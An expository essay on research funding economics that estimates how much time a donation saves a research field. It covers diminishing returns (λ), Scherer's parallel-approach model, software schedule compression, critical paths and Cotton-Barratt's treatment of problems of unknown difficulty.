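Diminishing returns also affect when a donor should give. Under the proportional rule, a donor who could earn 5 per cent a year did better to wait. At λ = 0.5, €10 million brings the result forward by 6.7 days if given today, but by only 2.7 days if given in year nine, when it joins a much larger budget. Nine years of interest raise the later figure to 4.2 days, which is still less than the gain from giving today. In this example, the donor does better to give now if λ is below about 0.75 and to wait if it is higher.

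If the budget grows because of progress instead, the gift brings the result forward by λx/F(0), or 18 days, because it advances both the field and its future funding. At λ = 0.5, the time saved therefore differs by a factor of 2.7 depending on why the budget grows, compared with 7.4 under the proportional rule.

The same reasoning applies to a field whose funding has collapsed. Suppose cultivated meat companies keep raising as much each year as they did in 2025 until their product can compete on price. At λ = 1, a $10 million gift would save 49 days whether it arrived in 2025 or at the funding peak in 2021. At λ = 0.5, it would save 25 days if it arrived in 2025 but only six if it arrived in 2021, because companies were raising far more then and the gift would have paid for more of what others were already doing.

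### How large is λ?

Published estimates vary widely. Sequeira and Neves (2020) combined them in a meta-analysis, *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, and found an average of only about 0.2, with some evidence of publication bias. Estimates tended to be higher in studies that measured effort by counting research workers and in studies that used instrumental variables, a technique for isolating changes in effort unrelated to progress itself. They tended to be lower in studies of rich countries alone.

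Estimates of λ that use instrumental variables are higher, which suggests that 0.2 may be too low. Random errors in measuring research effort bias estimates of λ towards zero, and instrumental variables can correct for this.

Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, used an elasticity of 0.4 for researchers to illustrate how research drives growth, and said that this agreed with their survey of existing estimates. They counted equipment separately, but a donor's money can pay for both. In their model, equipment's share of spending shows how much it contributes. That share is between 3 and 20 per cent in most American science and engineering, which would raise the elasticity for researchers and equipment together to between 0.41 and 0.5. In the standard case, the gift would then save 15 to 18 days.

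MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) use a higher value in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* to estimate how much a vast supply of AI researchers would speed up technology. They assume that 100 times the research effort over one year would produce about 30 times the progress, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.74 (they round it to 0.75). At λ = 0.75, making progress ten times as fast takes about 21.5 times the effort.

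They called their estimate conservative and cited earlier evidence that λ is above 0.5, but it is high compared with the meta-analysis. At λ = 0.2, 100 times the effort would make progress only 2.5 times as fast, and a tenfold acceleration would take 100,000 times the effort. No economy has ever changed its research effort that much within a year, so neither figure has come close to being tested directly. The choice of λ matters less for a small gift, but using 0.75 instead of 0.2 still raises the time saved from seven days to 27.

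### Why the estimates disagree

λ is hard to measure because research effort and technology usually grow together. If both grow at steady rates, the data determine only the ratio of those rates, r. US economic growth fits a λ of 1 with a φ of −2.1, but a λ of 0.5 with a φ of about −0.6 would produce the same steady growth. A gift would bring a result forward by 36.5 days in the first case and 18 days in the second.

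In the data that Bloom and colleagues had used, Erdil and colleagues found a correlation of 0.974 between research effort and productivity, so 67 years of figures contained about as much information for separating λ from φ as three independent observations would. Their best fit put λ at 1.33, with a standard error of about 0.8. Taken literally, that estimate implies that the standard gift would save 49 days, give or take 30.

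The data were consistent with a λ of zero, at which research effort has no effect on productivity, so they gave only weak evidence that this measure of effort mattered. The estimate of r, which assumes that λ is positive, was much more precise, at 0.25 with a standard error of 0.06. However, it does little to help a donor estimate the time saved, which depends on λ.

It is also hard to decide what to count as effort. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light, but so many kinds of research contributed to it, from electric generators to LEDs, that they could not construct a data series for the research effort. Erdil and colleagues point out that in computer chess, one could count the people who work on the leading programs or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software. In a new field the narrow count usually grows much faster, so the same progress looks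 like a poorer return. Donors face this problem when they choose F. Cultivated meat uses cell-growing methods developed by medical researchers, and no budget for the meat industry includes that work.

Results are also hard to measure. Erdil and colleagues cite one estimate that Chinese productivity grew by 3.6 per cent a year from 1978 to 2004, and another, based on different figures for national income, that it hardly grew. Patents can mislead researchers who use them to measure effort. If a change in the law leads companies to file more patents, measured effort will rise without any matching progress, and the researcher will conclude that λ is very low.

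λ describes the effect of extra research effort, but extra money may not increase effort in proportion. When a field has few qualified people, part of any extra money goes on higher pay for those already there. If 10 per cent more money buys only 7 per cent more research effort, and λ is 0.5, the field speeds up by about 3.5 per cent. The gift in the standard case then saves 13 days instead of 18.

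### Are the extra researchers less able?

A count of researchers can also overstate effort if newcomers are less able than the people already in the field. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, argue that this happened in the United States. The number of researchers grew sixfold between 1960 and 2017, and their share of the labour force rose from 0.6 to 1.4 per cent. If the people best suited to research tend to enter it first, such an expansion must lower researchers' average ability.

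Ekerdt and Wu inferred ability from earnings because they could not observe it directly. Researchers who left for other work earned about 8 per cent less than those who stayed, which suggests that researchers who were close to choosing other work were less able than typical members of the profession. Earnings among graduates had also become more unequal as more people went to university, as one would expect if the newcomers were less able. From these patterns they estimated that the average ability of American researchers had fallen by 49 per cent, almost all of it because of the expansion of university education. The proportion of graduates who went into research declined, which raised average ability slightly.

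The estimated size of the fall depends on the assumption that self-selection explains the whole increase in the spread of earnings. If something else contributed, such as growing rewards for the most successful scientists, the true fall was smaller. In a July 2026 appendix to the paper, Ekerdt and Wu estimate the fall at 52.6 per cent between 1960 and 2021 and add evidence from patents. Inventors who obtained their first patent in the 2010s received about 43 per cent fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after adjustment for the year of the patent. Ekerdt and Wu note that differences in experience could explain part of this gap.

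According to the latest summary of *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, if researchers' average ability has halved, research productivity has fallen half as much as earlier studies found. MacAskill and Moorhouse interpreted this as a claim about λ, with falling ability accounting for about half of the apparent stepping-on-toes effect. On that reading, λ should be closer to 1 for AI researchers, whose quality need not fall as their numbers grow.

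Ekerdt and Wu distinguish duplication, which depends on the number of researchers, from average ability, which depends on researchers' share of the workforce and stops falling once that share stops rising. They used their result to revise φ. Ignoring ability gives a φ of −0.8 for their data. Their correction makes predicted long-run growth 1.85 times as high, which implies a φ of around zero. Since φ cancels out of λx/F, revising it does not change the time a gift saves when the budget is constant.

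Falling ability among researchers may not reduce the amount of research a euro buys either. In their model pay follows ability, so a researcher who is half as productive also costs half as much. A university that pays everyone on the same scale doesn't save money on less productive researchers, so a donor who funds extra posts there may get less research per euro than the university's average. This is a reason to ask whom a grant would allow a laboratory to hire, since national figures don't show this.

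### Keeping up with other people's work

A larger field can lose speed through duplication and weaker recruits, and also because its members have more of each other's work to absorb. *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (Nunn, Horner and colleagues, 2026) models this last effect mathematically. In the model, each researcher has a level of knowledge and acts at random times, on average once per unit of time. Each action either raises the researcher's level by one step or raises it to that of a more knowledgeable colleague.

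In the version with full information, everyone knows who is ahead. Researchers at the front innovate and the others catch up. A lone researcher advances one step per unit of time. After one of two researchers moves ahead, each is equally likely to act next. If the leader acts, the front advances. If the follower acts, the two are level, and the next action by either one advances the front. An advance therefore takes one and a half actions on average, so two researchers move the front only a third faster than one.

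Nunn and colleagues show that, for large communities, the speed of advance grows as the square root of the number of researchers, which means a λ of 0.5. A community of 100 advances about eight steps per unit of time, and one of 10,000 about 80. Innovations make up 8 per cent of researchers' actions in the smaller community and 0.8 per cent in the larger one, and the rest of their time goes to catching up.

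In the low-information version, researchers don't know who is ahead, so they choose at random between innovating and copying a random colleague. The community moves less than one and a half times as fast as a lone researcher who always innovates, however large it is. Extra researchers eventually add almost nothing, and λ falls towards zero. Any other rule for choosing between the two actions gives a best attainable speed between these extremes, so better communication within a field could help more than adding staff.

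No step in this model is harder than the one before it, yet output per researcher falls as the community grows. Nunn and colleagues point out that this complicates Bloom and colleagues' conclusion. Some of the decline that seems to come from ideas getting harder to find (a low φ) may instead come from the size of the research community (a low λ). The difference matters to a donor because only a low λ reduces the saving when the budget is constant. But the model follows a single line of research. In a real field, newcomers can start on a separate question, where they have less to catch up on, so λ for the whole field may be higher than 0.5.

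The table applies these values to a €10 million gift that a field spends now, when its goal is ten years away. The last column assumes that the budget grows with calendar time, at 20 per cent a year.

| Source | λ | Basis | Days saved, constant budget | Days saved, growing budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequeira and Neves | 0.2 | Average of published estimates | 7 | 4.9 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.4 | Assumption, researchers only | 15 | 6.6 |
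| Nunn and colleagues | 0.5 | Model with full information | 18 | 6.7 |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | 0.75 | Assumption | 27 | 6.1 |
| Bloom and colleagues | 1 | Assumption | 36.5 | 4.9 |
| Erdil and colleagues | 1.33 | Best fit to American data | 49 | 3.4 |

With a constant budget, the highest answer is nearly seven times the lowest. With a growing budget it is only twice the lowest, because a low λ reduces the work that the gift buys but also slows the field's later acceleration. A donor therefore has little to gain from a better estimate of λ if the field's budget grows over time regardless of progress. If the growth depends on progress, the constant-budget column applies instead, and λ matters as much as it does in a field that is not growing.

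## Buying time within a single project

The elasticity λ describes how a whole field responds to extra effort. A single project has a *time-cost trade-off*, a curve showing how much more it costs to finish sooner. Under the proportional rule this curve is flat, so the standard case costs €1 billion whether the field takes ten years or one.

In *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (2011), the economist F. M. Scherer recalls that he and M. J. Peck, studying weapons development in the early 1960s, identified three ways to finish a project sooner by spending more. Managers can put more people on each task, though each extra person adds less than the one before. They can overlap the steps, as makers of Covid-19 vaccines did in 2020 when they prepared for mass production before their trials had ended. Or they can try several solutions at once, in case one fails. The cost of this last method is the easiest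 to calculate, because it follows from probability alone.

### Ten ways to solve one problem

Scherer (1966), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, modelled a problem with many possible solutions, each unlikely to work. Thomas Edison, for example, is said to have tested 1,600 materials for his lamp filament, and the discovery of the antibiotic aureomycin followed tests on several thousand microorganisms. In the model, every approach has the same chance of success, costs the same and takes one period. The result of one approach does not affect the chances of another. One success solves the problem, and further successes add nothing.

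In his example, a team has ten approaches, each with a 20 per cent chance of working. The chance that all ten fail is 0.8¹⁰, or 11 per cent, so the project has an 89 per cent chance of success. The order and timing of the trials affect the cost but not the chance of success.

If the team runs all ten approaches together, the project takes one period and costs ten units. If it runs them one after another and stops at the first success, it needs the second approach only if the first fails (an 80 per cent chance), the third only if the first two fail (64 per cent), and so on. The average number of approaches it runs is

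1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8⁹ ≈ 4.5.

The sequence therefore takes about 4.5 periods and costs about 4.5 units on average. Running all ten approaches together costs more than twice as much because the team also pays for those that an earlier success would have made unnecessary.

Scherer's formulas also give the results for teams that run two or five approaches at a time.

| Approaches per period | Average periods | Average cost (units) | Extra cost per period saved, compared with the row above |
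|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.46 | 4.46 | – |
| 2 | 2.48 | 4.96 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1.33 | 6.64 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 10.00 | 10.3 |

Each further reduction in a project's time costs more than the last, because each added approach is more likely to be unnecessary. If a team runs two approaches at once, each with a one-in-five chance of success, the second is unnecessary only if the first succeeds, which happens 20 per cent of the time. If it runs ten, the tenth is unnecessary if any of the other nine succeeds, so the money spent on it is wasted 87 per cent of the time.

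A team that runs all ten approaches together spends money ten times as fast as one that runs them in sequence, and finishes about 4.5 times as fast. The elasticity of speed to spending is therefore about 0.65, since 10^0.65 is about 4.5. The elasticity falls steeply as more approaches run at once, from 0.85 when going from one to two to only 0.41 when going from five to ten. Scherer also counts a project as complete when it runs out of approaches without success. Sequences that end in success take 3.8 periods on average, which gives an overall elasticity of 0.58.

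Suppose the team in the model is trying one approach at a time, and a gift pays for a second approach in the first period. The gift equals one period's budget, so the proportional rule predicts that it will save a full period. It saves 0.8 periods on average, because there is a 20 per cent chance that the first approach would have worked anyway. If each approach had only a 5 per cent chance, the gift would save 0.95 periods, so the rule would be almost exact. But if each had a 20 per cent chance and the team were already running five of its ten approaches at once, adding one more in the first period would save only a third of what the rule predicts. The rule is therefore much more accurate for a slow search among unlikely approaches than for a crash programme.

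### The price of certainty

The extra cost of finishing sooner also depends on how sure funders want to be of success. Scherer compared the cost of running every approach in one period with the cost of spreading them evenly over 25 periods.

| Chance that the project succeeds | Cost of the one-period version, as a multiple of the 25-period version |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.4 |
| 80% | 2.0 |
| 90% | 2.5 |
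| 95% | 3.0 |
| 99% | 4.3 |

To raise the chance of success from 90 to 99 per cent, a team needs twice as many approaches. The extra approaches add little to the expected cost if the team tries them one at a time, because it will usually succeed before reaching the end of the list, but running them all at once means paying for every one.

Whether it is worth paying more for speed depends on how much benefit the result will bring. In the example with ten approaches, trying two at a time instead of one pays for itself if one period of benefits is worth more than about a third of a unit. Trying ten at a time instead of five costs another 3.4 units and brings success one period sooner in only 22 per cent of cases, so a period of benefits must be worth more than 15 units to justify the expense.

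American officials who wanted an atomic bomb during the Second World War valued time very highly. They first backed five methods of producing the material for it, each expected in May 1942 to cost about $100 million, and took four of them into production. According to Scherer, the ranking of the methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943. If officials had backed only the current favourite, they could easily have chosen one that failed. Centrifuge separation, one of the two favourites in December 1941, proved intractable, and they cancelled its production plant less than a year later.

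A team that can spread its trials over several periods does best to leave most of them until the later periods, because it may succeed before it needs them. For 60 approaches, each with a 5 per cent chance of success, Scherer found that the cheapest schedule over six periods was to try 6, 7, 8, 10, 12 and then 17. This cost only 3.3 per cent less than trying ten in every period, so the total time allowed matters far more than exactly how the trials are divided among the periods.

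### When going faster costs less

Scherer accepted that working in strict sequence is sometimes both slower and more expensive. Teams that work at the same time can exchange ideas, share equipment that none could justify alone, and try harder because they have rivals. A moderate amount of parallel work may then lower the cost, so the curve turns upwards again for very slow projects.

He doubted that these effects were strong enough to remove the trade-off. A team usually learns more from a finished trial than from one still running, which favours working in sequence. Small projects can hire specialists as consultants and use outside laboratories' equipment. Parallel teams inside one organisation tend to follow the ideas its leaders favour, which also weakens the assumption that approaches succeed or fail independently. If all ten rest on the same mistaken idea, they will fail together, and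 the true chance of success is well below 89 per cent.

Scherer's assumption that further successes add nothing also makes parallel work look less valuable than it is. A team with three working designs can choose the best one instead of having to use the first that worked.

The economist Richard Nelson gave an example in 1961 in which parallel work saves both time and money. An air force wants a new fighter. Building and testing a prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. The tests have a 40 per cent chance of showing that the design is good, in which case it needs another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise it needs another $100 million and 50 months.

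| Strategy | Average cost | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90 million | 58 months |
| Two at once | $88 million | 50.8 months |
| Three at once | $91 million | 46.5 months |
| Up to three in sequence | $80.4 million | 65.7 months |

The second prototype saves more than it costs, because it raises the chance of finding a good design from 40 to 64 per cent and so often avoids the expensive route. Scherer pointed out that Nelson had left out the option in the last row, in which the air force drops a poor design and builds another prototype. That option is the cheapest and the slowest, so including it restores the trade-off between cost and time.

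Nelson's example shows that the proportional rule can underestimate how much time a donor's gift saves. With one prototype, the project spends about $1.55 million a month on average, so by the rule a $10 million gift should save 6.4 months. A gift that pays for a second prototype saves 7.2 months. Early tests cost little compared with the development that follows, so spending a little more to choose well can save a lot of later work. A third prototype saves only another 4.3 months.

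### Evidence from industry

The trade-off between time and cost is hard to measure because organisations almost never do the same project twice at different speeds. Researchers have to ask managers what would have happened at a different speed, or compare projects that also differ in other ways.

Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues (1971), in *The Time-Cost Trade-Off Function, Overlapping Stages, and the Timing Decision*, studied the trade-off between time and cost in 29 product innovations. They examined why cost responded more strongly to time in some projects than in others, and compared each project's duration with the one that would have maximised its expected profit. Their conclusions about the best timing depended on managers' estimates, which have the advantage of comparing different schedules for the same project but describe schedules that nobody tried.

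In *Time-Cost Tradeoffs*, Teece (1977) estimated how cost varied with completion time for 20 projects that set up factories abroad using American technology. Finishing a project faster cost more, and cost rose more steeply with speed in large projects and in those whose technology nobody had yet sold commercially. If the same is true of research, a donor should expect to pay the highest premium for speed on large projects that attempt something new.

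More recent evidence from the oil and gas industry suggests the opposite. In *Time Compression (Dis)Economies*, Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida (2018) studied 459 investment projects around the world between 1997 and 2010. They estimated that finishing a month sooner would have cut the cost of a project by $6.3 million on average, and that going faster would have raised the cost of only 12 per cent of the projects.

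Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida do not reject the trade-off between time and cost, but a badly run project can be slower and more expensive than it needs to be, so its managers can improve both. The firms that were better at working quickly tended to be larger, have more experienced managers, invest more in research and work in richer, more stable countries. General Bernard Schriever, who ran the US Air Force's ballistic missile programme, similarly insisted in the early 1960s that the quickest approach was also the least expensive. Delays add to the cost of offices and support staff. But a donation does not by itself improve management, so a donor can't assume it will produce these savings. Oil and gas projects also involve much more construction than research.

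### Why comparing projects can mislead

The largest of these samples shows how comparing projects can give the wrong impression. In *IR&D Project Data and Theories of R&D Investment*, Lichtenberg (1988) analysed 4,294 completed research projects that American defence contractors had chosen for themselves. The typical project lasted 1.4 years and employed about one professional full-time. He calculated how total effort, in years of professional work, varied with a project's length.

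| Type of project | Number of projects | Extra effort in a project that lasts 1% longer |
|---|---|---|
| Basic research | 66 | 1.27% |
| Applied research | 1,070 | 1.08% |
| Development | 2,598 | 0.91% |
| Concept studies | 560 | 0.87% |

Longer projects took more effort in every category. But the figures compare different projects, and a hard problem takes both more time and more work than an easy one, so they don't show the trade-off between time and cost within a single project. Reading them as a trade-off curve would imply that a basic research project finished 10 per cent sooner would also cost about 13 per cent less.

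Scherer's model can produce the same pattern. Suppose two teams each have ten approaches to try in sequence, and each approach has a 20 per cent chance of working for the first team and a 10 per cent chance for the second. On average, the first team takes 4.5 periods and spends 4.5 units, while the second takes 6.5 periods and spends 6.5 units. Across the two projects, cost rises in proportion to time, an elasticity of 1. Yet to finish in a single period, either team would have to spend ten units by trying all its approaches at once. The two projects differ in cost and time because they differ in difficulty, but a donor wants to know how changing the money affects the time when the difficulty stays the same.

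Hidden difficulty could also affect the estimates for oil and gas. A project that runs into unexpected rock or a hostile government will finish late and over budget, and unless the statistical analysis fully accounts for such problems, it will underestimate the cost of finishing a project sooner.

Lichtenberg found that contractors with projects still under way planned to put 30 per cent more effort into the next year than their yearly average so far. Plans tended to exceed actual effort by about 14 per cent, which explains about half of the difference. The rest suggests that spending rises as a project nears its end. Because this growth follows progress, a gift does more at the start, provided that money can speed up the early stages.

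### Adding people to software projects

Software has some of the highest estimates of the extra cost of finishing a project sooner. In *The Mythical Man-Month*, a 1975 book on managing programmers, Fred Brooks wrote that adding people to a late software project makes it later, a claim now known as Brooks's law. New programmers have to learn the system from those who already know it, and a larger team has more pairs of people who need to keep in touch, rising from 45 pairs in a team of ten to 190 in a team of 20.

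A made-up example shows when the law holds. Four programmers have five months of work left. Their manager adds four more, who contribute nothing for two months and take up half of the original team's time while they learn. In those two months the team does what it would normally do in one. All eight then finish the remaining four months' worth of work in two months, so the project takes four months instead of five. If only two months of work had been left when the new programmers arrived, they would have delayed the project by half a month. In this example they help only if more than three months of work remain.

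An article in Communications of the ACM (2019), a computing magazine, dismisses the law as a description of bad management. It cites instead a result that goes back to the software engineer Barry Boehm and appears in Steve McConnell's 2006 book on cost estimation. According to the studies McConnell surveyed, extra staff can shorten a well-planned software project by at most about 25 per cent. A project with a sensible schedule of 12 months therefore cannot finish in less than about nine, however much money it receives. The studies differ on how much it costs to shorten the schedule. They also differ on whether a project saves money by taking longer than planned, which fits Scherer's suspicion that the curve may bend back.

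The 25 per cent limit in Communications of the ACM conflicts with Brooks less than it seems to. It applies to projects that plan for a larger team from the beginning, while Brooks was writing about projects that were already late, when newcomers have little time to make up for the time spent training them. The same donation can therefore speed up a project if spent early and delay it if spent near the end, which the proportional rule doesn't allow for.

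QSM, a company that advises on software estimates, reports in *Familiar Metric Management* that effort is roughly inversely proportional to the fourth power of the time allowed. Finishing in 90 per cent of the original time therefore takes 1.5 times the effort, and finishing in 75 per cent takes 3.2 times. QSM says that the relationship holds only over a range of about 30 per cent. One reader calculated that finishing a project in 60 per cent of the original time would take 7.7 times the effort, and QSM agreed that this was unrealistic because no such schedule was possible.

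Estimates like this one describe how total cost changes with time, whereas the proportional rule concerns how speed changes with spending per year. The two are easy to convert. If finishing 1 per cent sooner raises total cost by e per cent, the project must spend (1 + e) per cent more per year, so

elasticity of speed to yearly spending = 1 / (1 + e).

The proportional rule assumes that e is zero, which gives an elasticity of 1, while QSM's fourth power gives 0.2. If a project followed QSM's figure, doubling its yearly budget would make the work only 15 per cent faster, and a small gift spread over the project would save a fifth as much time as the proportional rule predicts. QSM bases the fourth power on experience with its clients, so the figure may not apply outside commercial software.

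### Steps that money cannot shorten

A trade-off curve that stops at 75 per cent of the original time implies that part of every project has a minimum length. A simple formula adds such a minimum to the proportional rule:

T = T₀ + W/F,

where T₀ is the time that no amount of money can shorten, and W is the cost of the rest of the work. Suppose that four of the ten years in the standard case are fixed, perhaps because a trial has to follow its patients for that long, and that the waiting itself costs nothing. The other six years of work then cost €600 million. Doubling the budget halves those six years and leaves the four years alone, so the goal arrives after seven years. It saves three years instead of five, and no sum of money can save more than six.

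The table compares this with the standard case and with the diminishing returns of λ = 0.5.

| Yearly budget | Years to the goal, proportional rule | Years with four fixed | Years with λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| €100 million | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| €110 million | 9.1 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| €200 million | 5.0 | 7.0 | 7.1 |
| €500 million | 2.0 | 5.2 | 4.5 |
| €1 billion | 1.0 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Up to a doubling of the budget, the last two columns are almost the same. Someone who saw a field double its spending and finish in seven years could not tell whether researchers had duplicated each other's work or waited for a trial to end. But a small gift of €10 million saves 18 days if work is duplicated (λ = 0.5), and the full 36.5 days if four years are fixed and the field spends all of the gift on work that money can speed up.

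In practice, some of the gift may pay to keep a laboratory open during the wait. If the field spreads the gift evenly over all ten years, two-fifths of it saves no time, and the saving falls to 22 days. A gift that arrives when only the trial remains saves no time.

Learning may also be hard to speed up. In *The origins of time compression diseconomies*, Srikanth, Anand and Stan (2021) found that UK fertility clinics that built up experience faster had lower success rates. The effect was stronger in clinics that mainly treated complex cases. A clinic that treats 1,000 patients in one year may learn less from them than one that treats 1,000 in three years, perhaps because its staff have less time to see how earlier treatments turned out before starting new ones. If research teams learn in a similar way, a donor who pays for twice as many experiments this year may not get twice as much understanding.

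Some delays that look fixed depend on the study's design. A trial that must follow each patient for four years takes at least four years. But many vaccine trials end when a set number of volunteers have caught the disease, so doubling the number of volunteers roughly halves the wait. A donor who hears that a step takes four years should therefore ask why. Money won't help if cells must grow or patients must age, but it might if researchers are waiting for enough data.

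### The critical path

The formula treats a project as one chain of work followed or interrupted by a wait. Most projects have several chains that run in parallel and must all finish before the project does. The *critical path* is the longest chain of steps in which each must wait for the one before, and its length determines when the project finishes. Every other step has some slack, meaning it could take longer without delaying the result.

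A project in which every step is necessary can't finish until its slowest chain of steps is complete. In Scherer's model, by contrast, any one approach can solve the problem, so the project ends as soon as one succeeds.

Suppose a field spends €100 million a year on two lines of work, both of which it needs. Growing the cells costs €600 million and receives €60 million a year, so it takes ten years. Designing the factory costs €280 million and receives €40 million a year, so it takes seven. Growing the cells is on the critical path, and designing the factory has three years of slack.

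A gift of €10 million to the factory completes its design three months sooner, but the product arrives no earlier because the design was already due three years before the cells. The same gift to the cells brings the product forward by two months (61 days). This is more than the 36.5 days expected under the proportional rule, because the field spends only €60 million a year on the cells, which determine the arrival date. If the field divides the gift between the two lines in the same proportion as its own budget, €6 million goes to the cells and the product arrives exactly 36.5 days sooner.

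A gift to the factory can still save time through crowding out, if the factory's funders respond by moving €10 million of their own money to the cells. The funders must be willing to move it, and there must be work on the cells that the money can buy. A grant for engineers does not free up money for biologists if a separate agency with its own budget funds each group.

Funding only the critical path also stops helping once another line of work takes just as long. An extra €180 million for the cells would cut that work to seven years, the same as the factory. After that, both lines of work would have to be shortened to finish the project sooner, so each further year saved would cost €100 million instead of €60 million. Extra money therefore has diminishing returns in this project, even though the time saved on each line of work is proportional to the money spent on it.

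Donors rarely know for certain which line will finish last. Suppose there is a 25 per cent chance that the factory will prove harder than expected and take 11 years. A gift of €10 million to the factory then saves 91 days in that case and nothing otherwise, or 23 days on average. The same gift to the cells saves 61 days in the other 75 per cent of cases, or 46 on average. Giving 60 per cent to the cells and 40 per cent to the factory saves about 36.5 days whichever line is slower. The proportional rule is therefore a fair estimate for a donor who supports the whole field in the proportions it already uses. A donor who supports a single step needs to know whether that step is holding up the rest of the project.

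## Problems of unknown difficulty and logarithmic returns

Scherer's imaginary team knew that each of its ten approaches had a one in five chance of working. People working on fusion power or an unproved mathematical conjecture rarely know that much. They may not know even to within a factor of ten how much work remains, so they can't give a value for the fixed total W from which the proportional rule is derived.

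In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a way to calculate the returns to work on a problem without knowing how difficult it is. He considered problems that people have to solve only once. Each has a difficulty D, the amount of money or other resources needed to solve it. Spending less than D achieves nothing, and nobody knows D in advance.

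### Equal odds for each power of ten

Suppose that before a field starts work, its goal might cost anything from €10 million to €100 billion to reach. That range spans four tenfold intervals. Someone with no idea where the true cost lies might give each interval the same 25 per cent chance of containing it. This is called a log-uniform distribution because it is flat on a logarithmic scale.

The field then spends €1 billion without success. This rules out the two lower powers of ten, so the two that remain now have a 50 per cent chance each. The chance that the field succeeds by the time its total spending reaches Z is

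ln(Z / €1 billion) / ln(100),

where ln is the natural logarithm. Since ln(2) is 0.69 and ln(100) is 4.6, the next doubling of total spending has a 15 per cent chance of success. So does the doubling after that, as seen from today, although it costs twice as much.

| Total spent | Chance of success by then | Extra chance from a further €10 million |
|---|---|---|
| €1 billion | 0% | 0.22% |
| €2 billion | 15% | 0.11% |
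| €5 billion | 35% | 0.04% |
| €10 billion | 50% | 0.02% |
| €50 billion | 85% | 0.004% |

Money has diminishing returns here because the true cost of solving the problem is much less likely to lie between €10 billion and €10.01 billion than between €1 billion and €1.01 billion. This happens even though every euro buys the same amount of work, nobody duplicates anyone else's experiments, and the steps don't get harder.

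Cotton-Barratt chose the log-uniform distribution because it is easy to work with. He expected people's real beliefs about a problem's cost to form a smooth hump, which the flat line of the log-uniform distribution would match to within about a factor of two over the central range. He suggested using the distribution for problems where, before work began, no tenfold range of costs seemed more than about 30 per cent likely to contain the actual cost.

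Because the model has an upper limit, it oddly makes success certain within the next doubling once the field has spent €50 billion. A Pareto distribution, which has no upper limit, avoids this. It gives each extra euro an α/z chance of success, where z is the total already spent and α is a constant. With α at 0.22, the next €10 million has the same 0.2 per cent chance as before, and every doubling has a 14 per cent chance if all earlier spending has failed. Cotton-Barratt thought that most people would find it easier to guess an upper limit than a value for α.

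Both distributions give the next euro some chance of success, although researchers can often see that they are far from a solution. He accepted that an extra $100 spent on fusion today has almost no chance of solving it today. But this matters little to a donor whose gift replaces money that others would have spent much later.

### A higher chance or an earlier date

Logarithmic returns describe how extra money changes the chance of success by a given level of total spending. If a field will keep going until it succeeds, a donor needs to know how much sooner extra money will bring that success, and calculating this does not involve a logarithm.

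Suppose the field has already spent €1 billion and spends €100 million a year. If the true cost is €2 billion, the field is ten years from its goal, as in the standard case, and if the true cost is €100 billion, it is 990 years away. A gift of €10 million saves 36.5 days either way, because it replaces the last €10 million that other funders would have spent. The gift saves less only if the true cost is within €10 million of what the field has already spent, and the chance of that is 0.2 per cent. The average saving is therefore also about 36.5 days.

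The proportional rule therefore applies even if the total cost is completely unknown, provided its other assumptions hold. If researchers duplicate each other's work and λ is 0.5, the gift saves 18 days whatever the total cost.

These results are consistent with the table. The gift raises the chance that the field will have its result by any given future date. The increase is 0.22 percentage points today, 0.11 in ten years and 0.02 in 90 years. A year in which the chance is 0.11 points higher adds 0.0011 years of use on average. Over the 990 years before success is certain, these gains add up to a tenth of a year, or 36.5 days.

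Most of those 990 years are further ahead than any funder plans. The field has only a 39 per cent chance of succeeding in the next 50 years, so a donor who ignores everything after that should count 14 days instead of 36.5. This donor still doesn't need to know the total cost, but does need to estimate how likely the field is to succeed within 50 years.

### When funding may stop, or the result is needed by a deadline

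Suppose instead that the field's funders will give up in ten years if it has not succeeded, and that nobody will take over. There is a 15 per cent chance that the field would have succeeded anyway, in which case the gift brings the result forward by 36.5 days. That gives an expected gain of 5.5 days. There is also a 0.11 per cent chance, about one in 900, that the gift turns a failure into a success.

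The value of that small chance depends on how long the result would remain useful. If people would use it for 100 years, 0.11 per cent of that time is 40 days, seven times the gain from speed. The two effects are equal if the result would be useful for about 14 years. For a lasting discovery in a field at risk of losing its funding, counting only the time saved would therefore leave out most of the gift's value.

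When a result is needed only by a deadline, reaching it sooner has no extra value. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of breaking a cipher to read a single message, using techniques that will never be needed again. If the deadline is ten years away, the field will have spent €2 billion by then, and the gift adds 0.11 percentage points to its chance of success. If the field spent €200 million a year instead, it would reach €3 billion and the gift would add 0.07 points. Doubling the yearly budget therefore reduces the gift's value by only a third, because the €1 billion already spent stays the same. In a field without a deadline, doubling the budget halves the time that the gift saves.

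In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) applied this reasoning to safety work that has to be finished before a danger arrives. He assumed that the marginal chance of success is inversely proportional to the total resources the problem will have received by the time people need the answer. He added that replacing the assumption of logarithmic returns with a different curve could substantially change his models' conclusions.

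### The expected benefit of an extra euro

Cotton-Barratt thought that extra funding for ordinary research mainly brings solutions forward, since a research problem that has a solution will probably be solved eventually. *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014) calculates how much this is worth when other funders' spending is growing.

He wrote R(n) for the field's spending in year n. If the solution would have come in year n, an extra dollar today brings it forward by 1/R(n) years, which is the x/F(T) formula for a growing budget. Because nobody knows that year, he multiplied the benefit for each possible year by the chance of a solution in that year and added up the results. He assumed that other funders would not react to the gift, that spending had always grown and would keep growing at a constant percentage rate, and that a year's use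 of the solution had the same present value whenever it came.

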